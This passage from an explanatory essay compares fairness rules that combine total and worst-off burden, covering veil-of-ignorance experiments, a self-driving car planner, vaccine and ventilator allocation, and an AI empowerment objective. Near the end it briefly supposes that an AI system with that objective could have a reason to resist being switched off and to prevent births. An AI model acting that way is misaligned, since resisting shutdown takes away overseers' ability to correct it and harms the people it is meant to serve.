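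Frohlich and Oppenheimer varied the design to see whether it affected the result. They made the incomes more unequal, presented the payments as losses from a $40 credit, and removed every mention of justice from the instructions. In another version, students earned money by correcting spelling mistakes in passages of sociology, and a tax redistributed their earnings. Of the 18 groups that chose a rule in this version, 15 chose one that included a floor. When a group's earnings could not support its floor, the researchers set the floor at 80 per cent of the average.

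The instructions may have made maximin look worse than it is. Students were told that under this rule nobody's income could rise unless the poorest people's income rose too. Plain maximin doesn't forbid gains that leave the poorest no worse off, and leximin favours them. A fairer description might have won maximin more support, but probably not enough to change the overall result, since only one group in 81 chose it.

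Fisman, Kuziemko and Vannutelli (2020), in *Distributional preferences in larger groups*, found more sympathy for the worst-off. They asked people online to choose between hypothetical income distributions for seven or more individuals. Participants favoured distributions that gave the poorest person more, but showed little concern for other low incomes. These choices resemble a rank-weighted rule with a large weight on the poorest person, but they do not show that people would give that person absolute priority.

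### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to an AI system. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant was grouped with three computer programs to harvest trees for money, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. In four of the studies, participants believed the programs were people.

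Each participant chose one of two principles for an AI assistant. The assistant could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping people in the dense fields, or it could help the most disadvantaged. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

| Study | What was different | People analysed | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
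| 1 | Basic version | 209 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger sample | 776 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Played as a live game | 707 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 would turn an even split into a split of 72 to 28 per cent. The estimate of 9.3 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large studies are a better guide to the size of the effect.

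The researchers then gave each participant a new field and asked them to choose again. In study 2, some participants had originally chosen to help the worst-off but would now earn more under the other principle. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. Of the participants who had chosen behind the veil to maximise the harvest, only 29 per cent kept that choice when the other principle would earn them more. However, the second choice was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping a principle.

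Weidinger and colleagues conclude that concern for fairness, rather than caution about risk, drives the effect. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness explained 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk explained 6.5 per cent. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have mentioned fairness to justify a choice made for other reasons. The wording also seems to matter. In study 5, the charts still showed who would benefit, but without the phrase "most disadvantaged" the veil had no clear effect.

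These studies offered no compromise such as a floor, but that probably doesn't fully explain why their results differ from those of Frohlich and Oppenheimer. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students also ranked the four rules individually, with 30 points for first place and none for last. Before the group decision, maximising the average scored about 16 and maximising the lowest income about 8. Many of the students would therefore probably have chosen to maximise the average even if those had been the only two rules available. People may be more willing to give the worst-off priority when an assistant is handing out extra help than when a rule determines everyone's whole income.

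### What the choices can justify

The experiments are good evidence that real people behind a veil don't generally choose maximin. They are weaker evidence about which compromise people want, because different rules can select the same option. In the practice problem above, adding the logarithms of the incomes also selects distribution 3. A student who chose it might want a guaranteed floor or might think that an extra $1,000 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one.

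Frohlich and Oppenheimer go further and argue that the floor has a claim to be fair because people chose it under conditions that made them impartial. In support, they show that the Polish and North American students differed in many attitudes but made similar choices, and that students' backgrounds did not predict what their groups chose. These results make bias from social position less likely, but they do not show that impartial people choose correctly, since a cautious group and a group of gamblers could both be impartial and still disagree. Weidinger and colleagues accept that such evidence cannot settle the moral question. In Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI*, they call their work a proof of concept and say that choosing principles for AI also requires democratically legitimate procedures.

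Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote a better argument for the floor from the philosopher R. M. Hare, one that doesn't depend on how many students agree with it. People insure their houses because losing a home they couldn't replace would be a calamity. Insurance rules out that calamity without making the worst outcome as good as possible, and Hare thinks Rawls's arguments support only this kind of protection. His argument suggests setting a cap at the point where a burden becomes calamitous.

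An experiment could still help a designer find out whether the people affected by a system would accept its rule, but the participants would need to be those people and to consider the burdens the system actually imposes. Choices about trees and student payments are weak evidence of how patients would trade a risk of death against shorter waiting times. Some of those affected, such as infants and animals, cannot take part, so someone else would have to judge how much their burdens should count.

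## How have published objectives combined total and worst burden?

Four published designs apply mixed rules to particular decisions: planning a self-driving car's path, distributing vaccines, allocating ventilators, and guiding an AI system meant to preserve people's control over their lives. All the results described here come from simulations or mathematical models, not from systems in use.

### A planner for self-driving cars

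*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that generates many possible paths for a car and follows the one that minimises its objective function, repeating this ten times a second. For each path, it estimates the risk to the people in the car and to every road user the car's sensors detect, so it does not count a cyclist hidden behind a lorry.

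A person's risk $R_i$ is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Harm is the chance of a serious injury, from 0 to 1. The planner estimates it from speed, mass and angle of impact, using a formula fitted to US crash records, with separate versions for people in vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The estimate does not use age or gender.

The doctoral thesis that followed, Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the full risk cost for $n$ road users as

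$$w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n}\sum_{i} r_i R_i.$$

- $J_B$ is the average risk, which the thesis calls the Bayes principle.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- $J_M$ is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1. The thesis calls this the maximin principle.
- $r_i$ is a person's responsibility for the danger, from 0 up to but not including 1. If a driver who runs a red light has $r_i = 0.3$, that driver's risk counts for only 70 per cent of its usual amount in the average.

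The planner adds up penalties for slow progress and discomfort. It also rejects any path whose risk exceeds a cap. If every path exceeds the cap, it considers only risk.

The maximin term considers only the size of the worst possible harm and ignores its likelihood, so it differs from a peak burden rule applied to risk. In one of Geisslinger's examples, two people are certain to suffer harms of 0.6 and 0.5 under option A, while under option B each has a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 1. The maximin term selects A, since 0.6 is less than 1. But the highest risk is 0.6 under A and 0.5 under B, so a rule that minimised the highest expected burden would select B.

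The 2022 paper used equal weights as an example and left the final choice to social consensus. For the thesis, Geisslinger ran an online survey with nine questions about two people facing different risks. One question had two options. In one, the first person had an 80 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6 and the second person was safe. In the other, the first person had a 70 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second person had a 20 per cent chance of a harm of 1. The average risk is 0.24 in both, so the choice depends on whether a participant cares more about equal risks or about avoiding the gravest harm.

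The 247 usable responses gave average weights of 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. Four fifths of the participants were men, and most participants were German. For 81 per cent of participants, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7 per cent for random answers, so the three principles describe these people's judgements fairly well. Geisslinger notes that an average of conflicting views is a compromise, not a consensus.

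He then tested six planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, many designed to be dangerous. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so he left out the responsibility term. The table shows the total harm from all collisions. The figures for other vehicles are the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to pedestrians and cyclists.

| What the planner minimises | Own car | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other vehicles | Total |
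|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Own risk only | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Average risk | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Inequality of risk | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Greatest possible harm | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

The maximin term alone did worse for every group than either the average-risk or the equality term, and its total risk was almost as high as that of a planner with no risk term. A likely reason is that it avoids severe but very improbable collisions by allowing more probable ones. The result is therefore evidence against ignoring probability, but it doesn't show that giving priority to whoever faces the highest risk is a mistake.

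The mixed planner performed almost exactly like the one that minimised average risk. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists was 0.08 lower and total harm 0.31 higher, but differences this small could easily be due to chance when there are few collisions. The differences from the selfish planner were clearer. Harm to pedestrians and cyclists was 1.91 lower, while harm in the planner's own car was 0.51 higher and harm in other vehicles 1.07 higher. Other vehicles therefore took on about twice as much added harm as the planner's own car, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the self-driving car.

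Group totals do not show what happened to the most affected individual. The closest evidence is a comparison of the 100 highest risks that each planner produced. Pedestrians and cyclists faced most of the highest risks outside the car. These risks were lower under the mixed planner than under the selfish one. Among the three single-principle planners, they were highest under the one that minimised only the greatest possible harm.

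Adding the cap made more difference than mixing the principles. With a cap of $10^{-5}$, the mixed planner's total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. With a tighter cap of $10^{-6}$, it rose to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this rise partly to the simulation, in which other drivers do not brake for a slow car.

The Technical University of Munich announced plans in a press release to test the software on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR (TUM, 2023). The thesis, which the university accepted in April 2024, still describes road testing as future work.

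### Weights on vaccination policy

Zarebski, Tellioglu and colleagues (2025), in *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling of infectious disease*, simulate a COVID-19 epidemic in a city based on Melbourne. The city has 4,395,000 people under 70 and 605,000 aged 70 or over. Burden is the expected number of days in hospital from infection or vaccine side effects. A planner decides what share of each group to vaccinate before the epidemic starts.

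The objective is

$$(1 - w_I - w_V)\,T + w_I E_I + w_V E_V,$$

where $T$ is the total burden, $E_I$ measures inequality between the groups in the burden of infection, and $E_V$ does the same for side effects. Each term is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Inequality is the distance between each group's burden and its proportional share of the total. For groups of sizes $N_1$ and $N_2$ with burdens per person of $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, this works out as

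$$\frac{2N_1N_2}{N_1+N_2}\,|\ell_1-\ell_2|,$$

so the penalty is proportional to the gap between the two groups' average burdens.

Zarebski and colleagues call each choice of weights an "ethical framework" and recommend none of them. They compare three extreme settings, first with unlimited vaccine and then with a million doses, enough for a fifth of the population. The second and third settings give total burden a weight of 1 per cent, mainly to break ties.

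| Main aim | Unlimited vaccine | One million doses |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total burden | Vaccinate everyone | Vaccinate all older people, then give the remaining doses to younger people |
| Equal infection burden | Vaccinate everyone | Vaccinate all older people and no younger people |
| Equal side-effect burden | Vaccinate only about 30 per cent of younger people | Divide the doses, leaving some older people unvaccinated |

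The third setting is the worst for the group most at risk. An unvaccinated person over 70 who catches the virus can expect about 31 times as many days in hospital as an unvaccinated younger person. But a dose has three times the expected side-effect burden for the younger group, mainly because the vaccine occasionally causes heart inflammation in young men. To equalise side effects, the planner must therefore vaccinate older people at three times the rate of younger people. If all million doses were used this way, about 16 per cent of younger people and 48 per cent of older people would be vaccinated, and more than 300,000 older people would go without.

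Under the second setting, the planner leaves 395,000 doses unused when supply is limited. A peak burden rule would not, because older people bear more than younger people even when all older people are vaccinated, and vaccinating some younger people protects older people a little by slowing the epidemic. Suppose that using the spare doses lowers the burden per person from 4 to 2 in the younger group and from 10 to 9 in the older group. Both groups are better off, and both the total and the peak fall. But the gap between the groups grows from 6 to 7, so a large enough inequality penalty makes the change score worse. The penalty can therefore violate even weak Pareto, which the sum, the maximum and leximin all satisfy.

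Zarebski and colleagues acknowledge that withholding available vaccine could breach the medical principle of doing no harm. Their model withholds vaccine only when equality of infection burden has a weight above 0.8. Equality of side effects changes the policy at much lower weights, about 0.1 with unlimited vaccine and 0.5 with a million doses. As often happens with weighted sums, most intermediate weights lead to the same policy as one of the extreme weights.

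The model divides people into only two age groups. It counts a 30-year-old with a weak immune system as an average younger person, so the results cannot show how any of the settings affects the most vulnerable individuals. The epidemic is deterministic, and its parameters were chosen to be realistic rather than to reproduce what happened in Melbourne.

### A triage rule that depends on how bad things are

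In ordinary times, hospitals often treat the sickest patients first, but many emergency guidelines call for saving as many lives as possible. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, look for a single rule that makes this shift. Each patient's welfare $x_i$ is their probability of survival, so higher is better.

They start from a weighted average with worst-case weights:

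$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_i \pi_i x_i.$$

An opponent picks the most damaging weights $\pi_i$, as in the earlier minimax formula, but only from a permitted set $\Pi$. If the set contains only equal weights, the score is the average survival probability. If it contains all non-negative weights that add up to 1, the score is the lowest survival probability. Sets between these two extremes give mixtures of the two scores.

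The size of the set then has to depend on how well society is doing, which can lead to a contradiction. Suppose two patients need the same ventilator. Without it, the weaker patient has a 30 per cent chance of survival and the stronger patient 60 per cent. The ventilator multiplies either patient's chance by 1.5. Treating the stronger patient gives the higher average chance, 60 per cent, and treating the weaker one gives the higher minimum, 45 per cent.

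Suppose a hospital maximises the average when welfare is below 0.5, which it calls a crisis, and the minimum otherwise. If it assumes there is a crisis, it maximises the average by treating the stronger patient, but welfare is then 0.60, which is not a crisis. If it assumes there is no crisis, it maximises the minimum by treating the weaker patient, but welfare is then 0.45, which is a crisis. Whichever rule the hospital uses, the resulting welfare means it should have used the other.

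Echenique and colleagues avoid this by making the set of weights grow smoothly with welfare and requiring the welfare level that determines the weights to equal the score those weights produce. In their simplest version, the score $v$ is also the weight on the worst-off patient:

$$v = (1-v)\,\bar{x} + v\,x_{\min}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{\bar{x}}{1+\bar{x}-x_{\min}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average and $x_{\min}$ the minimum. The table applies this to the two patients, first with the original chances and then with all the chances halved.

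| Conditions | Who gets the ventilator | Survival chances | Average | Minimum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Weaker patient | 0.45, 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.45 | 0.488 |
| Original | Stronger patient | 0.30, 0.90 | 0.600 | 0.30 | 0.462 |
| Halved | Weaker patient | 0.225, 0.30 | 0.263 | 0.225 | 0.253 |
| Halved | Stronger patient | 0.15, 0.45 | 0.300 | 0.15 | 0.261 |

The weaker patient gets the ventilator under the original conditions, but the stronger patient gets it when everyone's chances are halved. Under the plain average, the stronger patient would get it both times, and under the plain minimum, the weaker patient would.

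The same shift occurs in a large population as the share of weak patients grows. Suppose weak patients have a 10 per cent chance of survival and strong patients 50 per cent, a ventilator doubles either chance, and there are enough ventilators for half of all patients. The formula favours treating every weak patient first if they make up less than 18.75 per cent of the population, and treating strong patients first above that share. If 20 per cent of patients are weak, none of them gets a ventilator and their chance of survival stays at 10 per cent, although there are more than enough ventilators to treat them all and raise it to 20 per cent.

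If there are too few ventilators to treat all the weak patients, some of them will have a 10 per cent chance whatever the hospital does. The minimum is then the same under every policy, so the rule compares policies only by their average. The plain maximum of burdens has the same weakness, but a version of the rule based on leximin or a tail average might avoid it.

Echenique and colleagues characterise one family of rules in which priority for the worst-off declines as welfare falls, and another in which it grows. As an example of the second, they cite governments that protected educational programmes for vulnerable students during crises. The theory does not establish which family to use, so someone has to choose on moral grounds both the family and how quickly the weights change.

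Real guidelines inspired the model. New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines, for example, aim to save the most lives in an influenza pandemic. They show that officials accept a shift of this kind, but they predate the formula and do not test it.

### An objective for preserving human power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose an objective for AI systems that does not require knowing what people want. The system tries to preserve and increase the power of the humans it interacts with, meaning their ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. The burden to avoid is a lack of this power.

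For each person $h$ and possible goal $g$, the system estimates a capability $C_h^g$ between 0 and 1. This is the probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, reduced for any delay. The person's power, measured in bits, is

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g \bigl(C_h^g\bigr)^{\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ must be above 1 so that reliable options count for more than uncertain ones, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can be sure of achieving any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power.

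The system combines people's power at a given moment as

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $\xi$ is positive. A person with $k$ certain options contributes $1/k^{\xi}$ to the sum, so maximising $P$ amounts to minimising a power sum in which each person's burden is $1/k$. With $\xi = 1$, two people with 1 and 16 options have a total burden of 1.06, and two people with 4 options each have a total of 0.5. Both pairs have 4 bits of power altogether, but the equal distribution is much better.

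Heitzig and Potham support this formula with axioms. Several are familiar from welfare economics: anonymity, continuity, separability, a requirement that more power for anyone improves the score, and a requirement that transferring power from a stronger to a weaker person improves it too. Another says that reducing everyone's capabilities by the same factor, as a common delay would, must not change how two situations rank. Two others express their particular concern with disempowerment:

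- *Disempowerment focus*: adding a person whose power is unlimited does not change the score.
- *Limited trade-off*: if two people are equally powerful, some losses to one of them are so large that no gain to the other can compensate.

Suppose two people have 4 options each and $\xi = 1$. Their total burden is 1/4 + 1/4, or 1/2. If one of them drops to 2 options, that person's burden alone is 1/2, so the total cannot fall below its original value however many options the other gains. But as with any power sum, enough moderate restrictions can outweigh a severe one. Eight people with 8 options each have the same total burden as one person with a single option.

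Adding anyone with limited power also lowers the formula's score, because that person adds a positive burden. A system that could influence births would therefore have a reason to prevent them, which makes the formula unsuitable for comparing populations of different sizes.

For the long term, the system maximises

$$L = -\log_2\, \mathbb{E}\Bigl(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P_u}\Bigr)^{\rho},$$

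where $t$ is the present, $P_u$ is the combined power at time $u$, and $\gamma$, which is unrelated to the exponent in the car planner, discounts the future. The parameter $\eta$ does for different moments roughly what $\xi$ does for different people. With $\eta = 2$ and no discounting, total burdens of 0.9 and 0.1 at two successive moments score 0.82, while burdens of 0.5 at both score 0.5, so the steadier history is better. A value of $\rho$ above 1 penalises uncertainty in the same way, by giving extra weight to the worst possible futures.

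The system combines across people at each moment and then across time, so it can overlook someone who is always at the bottom, as in the earlier example of the noisy machine. A person's power today already reflects some of their prospects, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative order of aggregation in an appendix.

Heitzig and Potham argue that a system with this objective would communicate clearly, follow instructions, accept correction, avoid irreversible changes, respect social norms and share resources fairly and sustainably. They also expect it to protect both humans and itself from harm. Self-protection may conflict with accepting correction, since a system that protects itself so it can keep empowering people could have a reason to resist being switched off. These predictions are all theoretical and concern simplified situations.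 Heitzig and Potham leave experiments and practical ways of estimating power to a companion paper.

### Units as hidden weights

Designers who combine several terms in one score must first put them on comparable scales, because the choice of units can matter as much as the ethical weights. Suppose plan A causes 1,000 days in hospital and leaves a gap of 10 days between two groups, while plan B causes 1,100 days and leaves a gap of 4. A designer weights the total and the gap at one half each and selects the plan with the lower score.

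| How the designer measures the terms | Score of A | Score of B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in days | 505 | 552 | A |
| Total in days, gap in hours | 620 | 598 | B |
| Both rescaled from 0 (best plan) to 1 (worst plan) | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| Rescaled, with plan C also available (2,000 days, gap of 5) | 0.50 | 0.05 | B |
| Rescaled, with plan D available instead of C (1,050 days, gap of 100) | 0.03 | 0.50 | A |

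Measuring the gap in hours instead of days reverses the decision, even though the plans and weights stay the same. Rescaling each term by its range removes this dependence on units, but the choice between A and B can then depend on which other plans are included. Plans C and D are never selected, but each stretches the range of one term and so shrinks the rescaled difference between A and B on that term. Zarebski and colleagues rescale their terms this way, using the range across all vaccination strategies. A weight of 0.5 in their model therefore does not represent a fixed trade-off in days in hospital, and could imply a different one in another epidemic.

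It is safer to choose the trade-off first and calculate the weights from it. Plan B adds 100 days to the total and narrows the gap by 6, so it is better only if narrowing the gap by one day is worth more than about 17 extra days in hospital. This comparison does not depend on the units the software uses or on what other plans exist.

Geisslinger's survey asked people about trade-offs of this kind using plain harm for the maximin term, but the car planner measured that term differently. In the planner's simulations, average risks were often around $10^{-5}$ because collisions are improbable, while the harm from a possible collision can be close to 1. Geisslinger therefore chose the exponent $\gamma$ to bring the average maximin cost into a range similar to that of the average risks.

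Changing the exponent $\gamma$ can change which path the car takes. Suppose one path has an average risk of 0.00004 and a greatest possible harm of 0.30, and another has an average risk of 0.00001 and a greatest possible harm of 0.31. With equal weights and $\gamma = 1$, the planner selects the first path, accepting four times the average risk for a slightly lower greatest possible harm. With $\gamma = 10$, the maximin terms shrink to about 0.000006 and 0.000008, and the planner selects the second path.

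No single exponent balances the terms in every case. At $\gamma = 10$, a possible harm of 0.9 still contributes about 0.35, thousands of times more than the average risk in either example. The survey's weight of 0.35 on maximin therefore reflects how participants traded plain harm against risk, but not how much the maximin term influences the planner's choice of path.
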